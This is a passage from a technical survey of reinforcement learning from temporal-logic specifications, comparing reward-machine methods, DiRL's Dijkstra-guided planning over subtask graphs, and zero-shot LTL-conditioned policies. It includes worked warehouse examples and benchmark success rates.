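Hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM) divides the task into options, small policies that are each trained to cause one transition from a machine state u to another state v. An option takes the environment's state s as input and ends as soon as the machine leaves u. It receives the machine's usual reward plus a bonus if the machine moves to v, and the designer can add a penalty for moving to any other state. A high-level policy chooses the next option based on (s, u). HRM trains all the options on every step, using the same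 relabelling as CRM.

This suits tasks that can be done in more than one order. If the agent has to bring both coffee and mail to an office, the high-level policy can learn to fetch the closer one first.

HRM can settle for a worse route, however, because each option is trained to finish its own transition as fast as possible, regardless of what comes next. In the original warehouse task, X or E and then C, the automaton has a single transition for "X or E", so HRM learns a single option for it. Suppose E is 4 steps from A and X is 6 steps from A in another direction, while C is 5 steps beyond X. The option goes to E because it is closer. The robot then has to walk back through A and X to get to C, which takes 4 + 4 + 6 + 5 = 19 steps in total. Going to X first takes 11. More training doesn't help, since the option is already optimal for its own reward.

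A designer could avoid this by giving X and E separate machine states, so that the high-level policy has two options. But a tool that minimises the automaton would merge the two states. Toro Icarte and colleagues illustrate the flaw with two coffee machines, where the agent always goes to the nearer one even if the other is on the way to the office. QRM and CRM find the shorter route in both cases because their estimates for one machine state include the value of what follows.

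### Shaping by value iteration on the machine

The last method adds intermediate rewards. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a designer can choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to every reward without changing which policies are optimal. The difficulty is finding a Φ that speeds up learning. Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, in *LTL and Beyond*, compute one from the reward machine alone. They treat the machine as a tiny MDP in which the agent can choose the label at each step, and find the value v(u) of each machine state by value iteration, a standard procedure that repeatedly updates each value from the best next step. They then set Φ = −v(u).

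For the X, A, E machine with γ = 0.9, the results are:

| Machine state | v(u) | Extra reward for staying | Extra reward for advancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | 0.81 | 0.081 | 0 |
| u₁ | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0 |
| u₂ | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |

The robot earns more per step the further it gets through the task, even before it has ever finished it. Over a whole run, the discounted extra rewards always add up to 0.81, whatever the robot does, so only the original reward for reaching E can make one policy better than another. For example, hitting an obstacle in u₀ earns 0.81 at once, because terminal states must all have potential 0, and staying in u₀ forever is worth the same, 0.081/(1 − 0.9) = 0.81.

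This guarantee also holds in random environments, where SPECTRL's shaping has none. But the potential depends only on the machine state. A robot one step from X earns the same extra reward as one in the far corner of the building, so the reward doesn't guide it toward X as a distance-based reward would. The method also works only for simple reward machines.

### What the experiments found

The 2018 experiments used three environments: an office grid with four delivery and patrol tasks, a grid based on Minecraft with ten crafting tasks, and "water world", a box of moving coloured balls that the agent must touch in various orders. The baselines were standard Q-learning on the product (with a neural network in water world) and two hierarchical methods with hand-chosen options. QRM did best in all three environments. In the office grid, it soon learned optimal policies for all four tasks, while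 the hierarchical methods learned slower routes and Q-learning had not found an optimal policy after 50,000 steps.

In these experiments the agent trained on several tasks in rotation. This favours QRM, which can use a step taken for one task to learn all the others. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore added single-task experiments in their later paper. On the hardest office task, over 60 runs, CRM still beat Q-learning, but by less than in the multitask experiments. The gap was much larger in the Minecraft grid, where rewards are rarer and they describe Q-learning alone as hopeless. HRM usually learned fastest at first, then levelled off at a lower performance than CRM.

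They also designed two tasks for a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, to show where each method fails. All the methods used DDPG as the learning algorithm, and the results are averages over 20 runs.

In one task the robot had to run back and forth between two points as often as it could in 1,000 steps. CRM averaged 9 laps and HRM about 6. CRM learned to brake before each turn, while HRM ran to the point at full speed and overshot. DDPG alone did no better than random after 30 million training steps, which took more than three days.

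In the other task, the robot had to pass four points in a row and reach a fifth, and it got a reward of 1,000 only at the end. HRM did best, taking fewer than 90 steps. CRM took about 120 steps in some runs but was unreliable. CRM's relabelling of a step helps only if the step would have earned a reward in some other machine state, and a robot that never gets near the last point has no such steps. With HRM, the robot earns a bonus at every point along the way.

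Shaping helped Q-learning and CRM in the grid environments but not in the continuous ones. It made HRM worse, and Toro Icarte and colleagues are not certain why.

The extra updates also take computing time:

| Average run time | Standard learning | CRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, one task | 2.5 seconds | 11.9 seconds | 16.1 seconds |
| Minecraft grid, ten tasks | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes | 62.4 minutes |
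| Water world, ten tasks | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours | 37.1 hours |
| HalfCheetah, laps | 7.7 hours | 6.4 hours | 5.2 hours |

This is usually a good trade for a physical robot, where each step is slow and causes wear, but it may not be for a fast simulator.

The experiments are strong evidence that a learner does better with access to the machine's structure than when it uses the machine only as memory. They provide less evidence about how access to structure compares with a well-shaped reward, because no baseline received a distance-based reward like SPECTRL's. The later experiments on DiRL used QRM and HRM as baselines.

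### One format for many logics

QRM's predecessor, LPOPL, worked directly on LTL formulas. Writing another such algorithm for every specification language would take a lot of work, so Camacho and colleagues proposed in 2019 to use reward machines as a common format. Users write in whatever language suits them, a translator produces a reward machine, and any algorithm for reward machines can learn from it. The languages they list include regular expressions, LTL on finite runs, a version of LTL for describing past events, two fragments of standard LTL, and parts of the programming language Golog.

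The user supplies a list of pairs (r₁ : φ₁), …, (rₙ : φₙ), each giving a reward and the formula that earns it. The translation has two steps:

1. Turn each formula φᵢ into a deterministic finite automaton, which is in an accepting state exactly when the run so far satisfies φᵢ.
2. Run all the automata side by side as one machine, and at each step pay the sum of the rewards rᵢ whose automata have just moved to an accepting state or stayed in one.

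Camacho and colleagues prove that this machine gives the same reward as the original list after every possible history, but its size can be a problem. Three automata with 4, 4 and 5 states can produce a machine with 80 states, and CRM would then make 80 updates per step. Even a single automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of its formula for most of these logics, although the translation tools work well in practice.

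The user also has to be careful about when a formula is true. Once the robot has reached E, the formula "eventually E" stays true, so the machine would give the reward again at every later step. To avoid this in their coffee example, Camacho and colleagues add a clause that allows the agent to be at the office with the coffee only at the last step of the run.

Reward machines don't cover all of LTL. As *Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic* (2024) points out, they can handle regular expressions, while LTL can also describe infinite behaviour. For example, in the pendulum task Eventually Always up, no finite part of a run determines whether the pendulum will stay up, so there is no moment at which a standard reward machine could reward it.

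A more practical objection is that translated machines give sparse rewards. According to *Skill Machines* (2022), the usual translation gives a reward of 1 on accepting transitions and 0 everywhere else. *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same problem in earlier methods based on LTL for finite runs, which reward completing the task but not progress towards it. Someone who writes a reward machine by hand can assign a reward of 0.2 for reaching X, but a formula doesn't contain that number, and asking the user for it would bring back hand-tuning.

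The group's own methods only partly address this objection. Shaping made no difference in Camacho and colleagues' water world experiments, which used neural networks, and CRM did poorly on the HalfCheetah task with a single distant reward. HRM handled that task, but it can miss the optimal policy. A common format removes the need for a new algorithm for each language, but the learner still has to find the first reward.

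### Two extensions from 2026

Both of the year's main extensions give the machine richer inputs than true-or-false propositions. In August 2026, Bozkurt and colleagues published reward machines for signal temporal logic that can be in several states at once. Each machine spreads a total weight of 1 over these states, and the weight on accepting states sets the reward.

One of their examples requires a robot to reach a target region and, whenever it leaves, to return within 1 time unit. Suppose all the weight is in the accepting state for "in the region", and the robot is inside but only 0.1 units from the edge. The machine allows for slight uncertainty in the robot's position and assigns a 0.6 chance that it is inside. The other 0.4 of the weight splits equally between the accepting state and a new obligation to return, whose clock starts at 0. The accepting state then holds 0.8, and with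 a scale factor of 0.1 the reward is 0.08. If the clock passes 1 before the robot has clearly returned, the weight left on that obligation moves to a rejecting state and never adds to the reward again.

Bozkurt and colleagues mention counterfactual experience as a possible extension, but they don't use the machine to share experience. Their results therefore don't measure the advantage that QRM and CRM get from the machine's structure.

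*Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, February 2026) uses the formula's structure and addresses sparse rewards directly. In its logic, a proposition can be a formula about numbers and other data, such as "within distance r of the shelf, carrying item H123, and the item weighs less than 10". At each step, an off-the-shelf program called an SMT solver checks whether the proposition is true, so nobody has to write a separate labelling function. The temporal part of the formula becomes an ordinary reward machine that gives a reward of 0 or 1.

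To deal with the sparse reward, they combine CRM with hindsight experience replay (HER), an older technique that learns from failures. If a car was supposed to park at one spot but stopped at another, HER stores the run a second time as if the second spot had been the goal. The combined method first copies each run for every machine state, as CRM does, and then applies HER to every copy. HER needs goals it can change, and the formula supplies them because it contains the target's coordinates as constants.

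Olivieri and colleagues tested this on four parking tasks and three tasks for a two-joint arm, using DDPG and 20 runs per method. In the hardest parking task, the car had to pass two checkpoints in either order and then park in a particular spot at the right angle. Only agents trained with both CRM and HER learned to do this. CRM alone worked well on tasks with more stages but did worse when the final goal was hard to find, and HER alone gave mixed results. No method was clearly best on the arm tasks, although agents trained with both learned faster on two of the three. CRM and HER seem to solve different parts of the problem, since CRM shares experience between the stages of a task and HER gives the learner successes to learn from before it reaches the real goal.

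## The case for planning over the formula while learning its parts

HRM can send the warehouse robot to E just because E is closer. Jothimurugan and colleagues designed DiRL (Dijkstra-guided reinforcement learning) to handle this kind of choice. It learns how reliably the robot can complete each subtask in the formula and uses Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, to pick a route through them.

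### The argument from task structure

Jothimurugan and colleagues make the general case for such algorithms in their *Communications of the ACM* article. Their argument has four premises:

1. The user writes the formula before training starts, so the learner can have all of it from the first step.
2. The formula contains the subtasks, the order in which they must happen, and the points where the agent has a choice.
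3. A reward function returns only a number, and the learner cannot read any of this from the number.
4. An algorithm that has the subtasks, order and choices can compare whole routes through the task and learn each subtask separately.

Proponents of planning over the formula conclude that an algorithm with access to the formula can learn complex tasks with less experience than a standard algorithm trained on a compiled reward.

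The most disputable premise is that a reward hides the formula's structure. Reward machines and SPECTRL's monitor both expose some of that structure, although SPECTRL's off-the-shelf learner doesn't use it to plan.

QRM and HRM use the structure in training, but Jothimurugan objects in his thesis that both are model-free at the level of subtasks. They learn by trial and error which subtask to attempt next, without building a model of the task and searching it. Model-free learning often works better for movement, where the physics is hard to model. But a task usually has only a few subtasks, and the formula already provides most of the model that a planner needs.

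The argument also assumes that the task has parts. If the robot only has to get to one hard-to-reach region, the formula is a single Eventually and there is nothing to plan. Jothimurugan and colleagues acknowledge that their approach then has little advantage over an ordinary reward.

### The charge of short-sightedness

Their main criticism of compiled rewards is that algorithms trained on them tend to be short-sighted. In the warehouse, a typical compiled reward is about the same for reaching X as for reaching E, since the formula doesn't mention the walls. In SPECTRL's monitor, for example, X and E are at the same depth, so reaching either moves the run into the same range of scores.

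Suppose the learner happens to master the trip to E first and so earns all the reward the first stage offers. To improve, it would have to give up that trip for the trip to X, which earns no more reward until the robot also finds the way from X to C.

This criticism concerns how the algorithm searches for a policy, not the reward itself, which is still higher for a run that reaches C through X than for one that gets stuck in E. Q-learning with enough exploration would eventually learn this, and QRM and CRM already include the value of later stages in their estimates. How much the problem matters therefore depends on the learner and on how much experience it can gather. In the nine-room tests that include this choice, DiRL learned the task, but the SPECTRL and reward-machine baselines did not.

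### From the formula to a graph

DiRL starts by translating the formula into an abstract graph, a directed graph without cycles. Each vertex stands for a region, meaning a set of environment states, and each edge stands for the subtask of getting from one region to another. An edge also has a set of safe runs, which are the ones the robot may use for that subtask. Jothimurugan and colleagues give one rule for each SPECTRL construct:

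- Eventually b gives two vertices, the start and the region where b is true, with one edge between them. Every run is safe.
- φ Ensuring b keeps the graph of φ. It removes the states that violate b from every region after the start, and the runs that ever violate b from every safe set.
- φ₁ ; φ₂ removes the start of the second graph. It then adds an edge from each final vertex of the first graph to each vertex that the removed start led to.
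- φ₁ or φ₂ merges the two starts into one.

For the warehouse formula, the "or" rule joins the graphs for X and E at the start, A, giving edges from A to X and from A to E. The sequence rule adds edges from X to C and from E to C, and the Ensuring rule requires every subtask to avoid the obstacles. The resulting graph has four vertices and four edges.

In the abstract graph, X and E are separate vertices, although the rest of the task is the same after either. The edges leaving them can therefore have different success rates. A minimal automaton merges X and E, which is why HRM had only one option for "X or E".

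A region can be a set of states rather than a physical place. For a robot arm with a 25-dimensional state, Jothimurugan and colleagues write a pick-and-place task as a sequence of four regions: the gripper is open just above the block, the gripper is around the block, the block is off the table, and the block is at its goal.

A run satisfies the graph if it visits, in order, the regions along some path from the start to a final vertex, and each stretch between consecutive regions is safe for the corresponding edge. By the equivalence theorem, an infinite run satisfies the formula if and only if it satisfies the graph. The translation therefore preserves every policy's probability of satisfying the formula, even in a random environment. The proof covers the four constructs one at a time.

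The graph is also small, with at most one more vertex than the formula has operators. The warehouse formula has six operators, so its graph could have had at most seven vertices. The number of edges can grow faster. For example, a choice among five regions followed by a choice among five others needs 25 edges between the two groups.

### Success rates as distances

The graph shows two routes to C but not which is better. DiRL has to learn that from the environment, and it stores the answer as a cost on each edge. If the policy for edge e succeeds with probability pₑ, the cost is

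c(e) = −log pₑ,

where log is the natural logarithm. A subtask that always succeeds costs 0, one that succeeds half the time costs 0.69, and one that never succeeds has infinite cost. The chance of completing a whole route is the product of its success probabilities, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The route with the lowest total cost is therefore the one most likely to succeed.

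Dijkstra's algorithm requires costs that are never negative, and costs converted from probabilities meet this requirement because probabilities never exceed 1. *Stochastic Reset Pathfinding* (2026) uses the same conversion for an agent that learns how reliable each edge is by repeatedly attempting paths. Its estimates include a bonus for uncertainty that can push them above 1, so the method caps them at 1 to keep the costs from becoming negative. DiRL estimates reliability by running each policy many times and counting the successes.

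Training a policy for every edge, measuring all the success rates, and then planning would be simpler but fails in practice, as Jothimurugan and colleagues explain in their tutorial. The simulator supplies starting states for A, but nobody knows in advance where in X the robot will be when it sets out for C.

Suppose the policy for X–C succeeds 95% of the time from the near half of X and 45% from the far half. If it is trained and tested from random points in X, its measured success rate is 70%. But a robot that enters the near half nine times out of ten will succeed 90% of the time, and one that enters the far half that often will succeed only 50% of the time. Training from random points also makes the learner practise from positions it may never encounter.

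### Learning and planning in turns

DiRL avoids this problem by training the subtasks in the order in which Dijkstra's algorithm needs their costs. It repeats the following steps:

1. Among the regions it has not yet processed, pick the one with the cheapest known path from the start.
2. If that region is final, stop and return the policies along the path.
3. Otherwise, run those policies from the start and record the states in which the robot enters the region.
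4. For each edge out of the region, train a policy that starts from those recorded states, using a standard learning algorithm. Estimate its success rate by simulation and convert it to a cost.
5. Mark the region as processed.

When DiRL trains an edge out of X, it already has a policy for reaching X, so it can find out which states the robot arrives in. If the final plan goes through X, the robot will start the next subtask from the same distribution of states as in training.

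The finished policy runs each subtask's policy until the robot enters the next region, then switches to the next subtask's policy. It has to keep track of the current subtask, which gives it the memory that history-dependent tasks require.

Suppose the learned policies in the warehouse succeed at these rates:

| Edge | Success rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A–X | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| A–E | 0.95 | 0.051 |
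| X–C | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| E–C | 0.05 | 2.996 |

DiRL then proceeds as follows:

| Region processed | Edges trained | Cheapest known costs afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A | A–X and A–E | E 0.051, X 0.105 |
| E | E–C | X 0.105, C 3.047 |
| X | X–C | C 0.211 |
| C | none, since C is final | |

The search goes to E first, as a short-sighted learner might, because E is easier to reach. DiRL then trains E–C, which almost always fails, so the route through E has a total weight of 3.047. X now has the lowest weight of the remaining regions, at 0.105, so the search goes back to it. Once DiRL trains X–C, the lowest-weight path to C goes through X, with a total of 0.211. DiRL returns this route, which succeeds with probability 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, compared with 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the route through E.

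The early success at E does no lasting harm because DiRL keeps separate policies for A–X and A–E and can use either one, whereas a single policy would have to unlearn going to E.

In this example DiRL trains all four edges, so delaying each edge's training until the search uses its cost saves no training. It would save some if E were harder to reach. If the success rate for A–E were 0.80, the cost of reaching E would be 0.223. The search would then reach C through X, at a cost of 0.211, before it processed E, and DiRL would never train E–C. In general, DiRL doesn't train the edges out of any region whose cost is higher than the goal's.

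### What the lower bound promises

Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that if the chosen path ρ has total cost c(ρ), the resulting policy satisfies

Pr[ run satisfies φ ] ≥ exp(−c(ρ)).

For the route through X, exp(−0.211) is 0.81. The proof multiplies the chance of completing the first subtask by the chance of completing the rest from the state where the first one ends, and repeats this along the path. The product is correct because DiRL measures each success rate from the states the robot actually reaches.

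The actual satisfaction probability can be higher than the bound, since a run can succeed in a way the plan didn't intend. A robot heading for X might stray through E and then into C, satisfying the formula without reaching X.

The bound applies to the policy DiRL found and does not compare it with the best possible policy. It also assumes exact success rates, while DiRL estimates them from samples. The costs depend on the trained policies, so a badly trained policy can make a good route appear too costly. If training on X–C had stalled at a success rate of 0.04, the route through X would have cost 3.324, and DiRL would have chosen the route through E, which succeeds less than 5% of the time. DiRL trains each edge at most once, so it would not have retrained X–C to correct this.

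### Where the compilation stops

DiRL still compiles rewards. It builds a shaped reward for each edge from the quantitative semantics of the target region and the safety constraint. If the formula is a single Eventually, the graph has one edge, and DiRL amounts to compiling the formula into a shaped reward and training on it.

*Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) groups SPECTRL's compiler, reward machines and DiRL together as methods that derive rewards from specifications. The dispute is therefore about how much of the formula to compile. SPECTRL compiles the whole formula into one reward, so its learner has to discover both how to move and which route to take. DiRL compiles only the subtasks and leaves the choice of route to a planner.

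This division limits the damage from a misleading reward. DiRL's reward for E–C ignores walls, as other distance-based rewards do. But the result is a low success rate on one edge, which the planner can avoid.

A program can use the graph for more than finding the best path. Jothimurugan's thesis extends the approach to several agents that each have their own formula, such as four cars at a crossing. The program combines the graphs of the cars that are supposed to succeed and learns a joint policy for each edge of the combined graph. It then ranks the plans by the cars' average chance of satisfying their formulas and checks whether any car could do better by departing from the plan. The number of plans depends on the formulas and the number of cars, not on the size of the environment. A reward function for each car would not provide this list of plans.

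### What DiRL gives up

The simple 0-or-1 reward is at least maximized by the right policy. But DiRL does not guarantee an optimal policy, as Jothimurugan and colleagues acknowledge in their tutorial.

One reason is that Dijkstra's algorithm assumes fixed edge weights, but the weight of a subtask in DiRL depends on how the robot arrived. Suppose the warehouse gets a door between E and C, which raises the success rate of E–C to 0.80, and the task now continues from C to a loading bay D. A robot that comes through X ends up behind a shelf in C and reaches D half the time, while one that comes through E has a clear path and reaches D 95% of the time.

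The best route goes through E and succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.72, but DiRL never finds it. The most reliable path to C still goes through X, with a success rate of 0.81 against 0.76 through E, so DiRL trains C–D only from behind the shelf. Its policy completes the task with probability 0.81 × 0.50 = 0.41. DiRL chooses the way to C without considering what comes afterwards, which is a milder form of the short-sightedness it should prevent. Jothimurugan and colleagues describe the search order only as an effective heuristic when edge weights are not fixed.

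The same thing can happen within a single subtask. DiRL trains a policy to enter a region at any point, even if some parts of the region are bad places from which to continue. Ambadkar and colleagues describe a task in a nine-room building where the middle region contains a trap that the robot can't leave. A policy that leads the robot into the trap has still completed its subtask. Their tool, AutoSpec, looks for such failures in recorded runs and removes the trap from the region.

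DiRL also commits to one path before the run starts. In the warehouse with the extra door, suppose the route through X succeeds 90% of the time from the west side of A and 30% from the east side, and the reverse is true of the route through E. If half the runs start on each side, either path succeeds 60% of the time. A policy that chose a path based on its starting position would succeed 90% of the time. Jothimurugan and colleagues mention this limitation and expect that a modified algorithm could remove it. The restriction remains in some later work, such as *Inductive Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Specifications* (2024), which equates the optimal policy for a SPECTRL formula with the optimal policy that follows a single path.

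### Restarting in the middle of a task

DiRL's last assumption is that training can restart from any state the robot has already visited, whereas a standard simulator can only return to an initial state. To practise X–C, DiRL starts the robot at one of the recorded points in X. This is easy if the simulator is a program that can save and reload its state. It is much harder with a physical robot, because someone would have to put it back in the right position, at the right speed, with everything around it as it was.

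As a workaround, Jothimurugan and colleagues suggest that the robot start in A, use the policies it has already learned to get to X, and practise the new subtask from there. If it fails on the way, it starts again.

This removes the assumption but uses more experience, because the robot must repeat all the earlier subtasks each time it practises a later one. Suppose a path has eight subtasks of equal length, and each needs the same number of practice attempts. With restarts, the robot needs eight units of experience. Without them, the first subtask takes one unit, the second takes two and the eighth takes eight, for a total of 36 even if the robot never fails along the way.

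## The case for giving the formula to the policy as an input

DiRL trains for one formula at a time. If the warehouse robot's task tomorrow is to visit C and then X, DiRL has to train new subtasks, even though the robot has already learned to move around the building. Other specification-native methods train a single policy on many tasks and give it the current formula, or part of it, as an input alongside the robot's observations. The goal is zero-shot generalisation, which means carrying out a formula not seen in training, without further training.

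### Why a compiled reward covers only one task

A policy trained on a compiled reward has no input through which the user can later request a different task. The automaton's state can't serve as that input, because its meaning depends on the automaton. State q₁ means "go to C" in the warehouse automaton but may mean "go back to A" in another. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) points out that training a separate policy for each automaton state works well for a fixed formula, but a new formula introduces states that have no policy.

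Training for every formula in advance isn't realistic. In a grid with 12 letters, there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 ways to ask for three different letters in a fixed order, even before adding choices or letters to avoid. LPOPL, the predecessor of QRM, trained on several formulas and reused the policies for their subtasks. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) notes that LPOPL can't handle a new formula with a subtask it never trained on.

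The objective therefore changes. The policy now has the form π(a | s, φ), and training should maximise

E[ J^φ(π) ],

the satisfaction probability averaged over formulas φ drawn from some distribution.

### Rewriting the formula during the run

A policy that reads the formula still needs to know how much of the task it has done. LTL progression, which Bacchus and Kabanza described in 2000, supplies this by rewriting the formula after every step to what remains of it. If σ is the set of propositions that are true now, the rules are:

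- A proposition p becomes true if it is in σ and false if it isn't.
- ¬, ∧ and ∨ stay where they are, and the rules apply to their parts.
- Next φ becomes φ.
- φ Until ψ becomes ψ′ ∨ (φ′ ∧ (φ Until ψ)), where φ′ and ψ′ are the rewritten parts.

It follows that Eventually φ becomes φ′ ∨ Eventually φ.

Take the task Eventually (X ∧ Eventually C). As long as the robot is outside X, the part in brackets becomes false and the formula stays the same. When the robot enters X, the rules give

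(true ∧ (false ∨ Eventually C)) ∨ Eventually (X ∧ Eventually C).

The left side simplifies to Eventually C. The right side adds nothing, since any run that satisfies it also satisfies Eventually C. So the whole formula becomes Eventually C, which becomes true once the robot reaches C. A safety constraint can make a formula false in the same way. For example, ¬O Until C becomes false as soon as the robot touches an obstacle before reaching C.

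The remaining formula tracks progress through the task, as the automaton's state does, but its text also describes what to do next. A policy that has learned to carry out Eventually C can do so whatever the original task was.

### LTL2Action and the whole formula

Vaezipoor and colleagues built LTL2Action (2021) on this idea. Each training episode starts with a randomly drawn formula. A graph neural network processes the formula as a tree, with operators at the branches and propositions at the leaves. Each node updates a list of numbers based on its neighbours, producing a single vector for the formula. The policy takes this vector and the robot's observations as input. The reward is 1 when progression turns the formula into true, −1 when it turns it into false, and 0 until then.

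The main argument for giving the policy the whole formula is that the best way to do the first part of a task can depend on what comes later. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) illustrates this with a small grid, based on one by Vaezipoor and colleagues. The agent must get a parcel and then either a hammer or a wrench, depending on the formula. Parcels are available in two rooms, but one-way conveyor belts lead into them, so the agent can't change rooms afterwards. An agent given only "get a parcel" has to guess the room and succeeds at most 50% of the time when the two formulas are equally likely. The paper's method, SemLTL, gives the policy a labelled automaton for the whole task, and the agent quickly learns to pick the right room.

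LTL2Action has two weaknesses. The network must learn the meaning of operators such as Until from rewards alone. Progression also can't signal success on an endless task. After the agent visits X, the formula Always Eventually X remains unchanged, so it never becomes true and the agent never receives a positive reward.

### Training on single goals and planning between them

Qiu, Mao and Zhu instead left formulas out of training in *Instructing Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Agents with Temporal Logic Objectives* (2023). Their method, GCRL-LTL, trains a policy to reach one randomly drawn goal at a time, such as "the yellow zone". It also learns a function V(s, g, g′) that estimates how well the policy can get from goal g to goal g′, given the current observation s.

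When the user supplies a formula, the method converts it into a Büchi automaton and then into a graph. Each edge from g to g′ has weight −log V(s, g, g′), and Dijkstra's algorithm finds the path with the lowest total weight. For an endless task, the method looks for a path to an accepting state plus a cycle back to that state, and counts the cycle's weight five times.

This is close to DiRL's planning, except that the estimates used here are available before anyone has written the formula. In the warehouse, a low value for getting from E to C would make the planner choose a route through X. The estimates are rougher than DiRL's, though, because V is an average over the states in which the robot might arrive. The planner also ignores the regions the robot must avoid, so the robot takes them into account only while carrying out the plan, when it may be too late to choose a safer route.

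### Sequences of regions to reach and avoid

DeepLTL combines planning over the automaton with a policy that looks ahead. It also starts from a Büchi automaton, and a depth-first search lists the paths that lead to an accepting cycle. The method then turns each path q₁, q₂, … into a sequence of pairs

(A₁⁺, A₁⁻), (A₂⁺, A₂⁻), …

where Aᵢ⁺ contains the labels that move the automaton from qᵢ to qᵢ₊₁, and Aᵢ⁻ contains the labels that move it anywhere else except back to qᵢ. The warehouse task becomes "reach X or E, avoiding O" followed by "reach C, avoiding O".

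One small network encodes each set of labels, and a recurrent network combines the sets into a vector for the policy. The recurrent network reads the sequence backwards, from the last pair to the first, so that the next thing to do has the most influence. The policy can learn to prefer X because C is already part of its input while the robot is choosing between X and E.

Training uses random sequences instead of formulas. The policy gets a reward of 1 for completing a sequence, −1 for touching something in the current avoid set, and 0 otherwise. The sequences get harder as the policy improves. In LetterWorld, a 7 × 7 grid with 12 letters that each appear twice, placed at random, training starts with one letter to reach and one to avoid. When the policy succeeds 95% of the time, training moves on to larger sets and then to longer sequences of up to three steps.

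Given a new formula, DeepLTL lists the sequences that would satisfy it and follows the one with the highest estimated value. It chooses again whenever the automaton changes state.

Jackermeier and Abate trained DeepLTL, LTL2Action and GCRL-LTL for 15 million steps in each of three environments. Besides LetterWorld, they used ZoneEnv, where a robot with distance sensors drives among eight randomly placed zones in four colours, and FlatWorld, a fixed map with overlapping regions. They wrote 16 test formulas, such as ¬a Until (b ∧ (¬c Until (d ∧ (¬e Until f)))). The table gives the lowest and highest success rate of each method across the formulas for each environment:

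| Environment | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld (5 formulas) | 41–79% | 82–100% | 97–100% |
| ZoneEnv (6 formulas) | 14–93% | 85–89% | 90–98% |
| FlatWorld (5 formulas) | 7–100% | 0–82% | 86–100% |

DeepLTL took fewer steps than GCRL-LTL on every formula in LetterWorld and ZoneEnv because it could position itself for the next goal while reaching the current one.

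In another test, the robot had to reach a green or yellow zone without touching blue first, and also visit magenta. Yellow was the safer choice in this layout, but GCRL-LTL, whose plan ignores safety, often headed for green and succeeded in only 9.2% of runs. LTL2Action, which takes the whole formula as input but doesn't plan, succeeded in 50.2%, and DeepLTL in 79.6%.

DeepLTL also handled sequences longer than those in training. It succeeded 98% of the time when it had to visit 12 letters in order, and 95% of the time on six-stage tasks with a letter to avoid at each stage. LTL2Action succeeded 89% and 13% of the time. The size of the automaton alone isn't a good guide to difficulty. DeepLTL succeeded 98% of the time on a formula whose automaton has 656 states, but only 82% of the time on "avoid a, b, c, d and e until you reach f, then go to g". Jackermeier and Abate attribute such differences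 mainly to the environment. Those five letters fill 10 of the grid's 49 squares. The avoid set is also larger than any in training, where the limit was three letters.

### One subgoal at a time

*One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) argues against giving the policy the whole sequence, because the policy can fail on a new formula whose sequence is longer than any it trained on. The paper's method, GenZ-LTL, takes the same kind of steps from the automaton but gives the policy only the current one, such as "reach X, avoiding O", so the input has the same form however long the formula is.

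The number of possible steps is still a problem. With n propositions there are 2ⁿ possible labels, and a plain encoding of one step takes n + 2ⁿ bits, which is 20 for four colours and 4,108 for 12 letters. GenZ-LTL avoids this by changing what the policy observes. Suppose the robot has a distance sensor for each colour. The policy then receives only two sets of readings: the distances to the zone it should reach and, in each direction, the distance to the nearest zone it should avoid. "Reach green, avoid blue" and "reach yellow, avoid magenta" therefore look the same to the policy, so practising one also trains it for the other.

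This requires sensors that work the same way for every proposition. It wouldn't work for a warehouse robot that knows only its coordinates and has to learn where X is. Guo and colleagues left FlatWorld out of their experiments because its agent observes only its position on a fixed map.

GenZ-LTL also treats avoidance as a hard constraint. With a reward of 1 for success and −1 for a violation, the policy with the highest expected reward may risk some violations if that makes success more frequent. GenZ-LTL learns a second value function for the worst future violation and requires the policy to keep this value at or below zero wherever possible. A penalty that depends on the state enforces the constraint during training, so nobody has to choose the penalty's size.

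The drawback is short-sightedness. In the warehouse, GenZ-LTL compares "reach X" with "reach E" without considering C, so it can make the same mistake as HRM and go to E because E is closer. If a subgoal takes too long, the method switches to another, but this doesn't help a robot that has already reached the wrong one. The agent with the parcel would again succeed only half the time.

### A common test

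In April 2026 the same four researchers published a benchmark for these methods. Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRLBench*, offer 19 variants of four kinds of environment:

- Letter, the grid of 12 letters, with a full or limited view
- Zone, the coloured zones, with a simple point robot, a wheeled car or a four-legged "ant", distance sensors or a camera, and fixed or moving zones
- Arm, a seven-joint robot arm that must touch or avoid coloured regions with its grippers, or with the grippers and the rest of the arm
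- a version of Zone with several robots.

They compared LTL2Action, GCRL-LTL, DeepLTL, GenZ-LTL and RAD-embeddings, a method that encodes the whole automaton of a finite task with a pre-trained network. Each trained for 15 million steps. The main test used two groups of formulas. Those in the first resemble the training tasks, for example "reach c avoiding a and b, then f avoiding d and e". Those in the second are longer than anything in training, for example "reach e avoiding c and d, then g avoiding f, then h, then j avoiding i, then k". The success rates, averaged over five training runs, were:

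| Method | Letter, familiar | Letter, new | Zone, familiar | Zone, new | Arm, familiar | Arm, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 59% | 1% | 58% | 4% | 37% | 0% |
| GCRL-LTL | 76% | 66% | 85% | 63% | 90% | 82% |
| RAD-embeddings | 91% | 79% | 92% | 69% | 96% | 75% |
| DeepLTL | 83% | 70% | 84% | 71% | 98% | 95% |
| GenZ-LTL | 98% | 94% | 98% | 96% | 100% | 100% |

LTL2Action barely generalises to these formulas. RAD-embeddings does well on familiar tasks but loses 12 to 23 points on new ones, while GenZ-LTL loses at most four.

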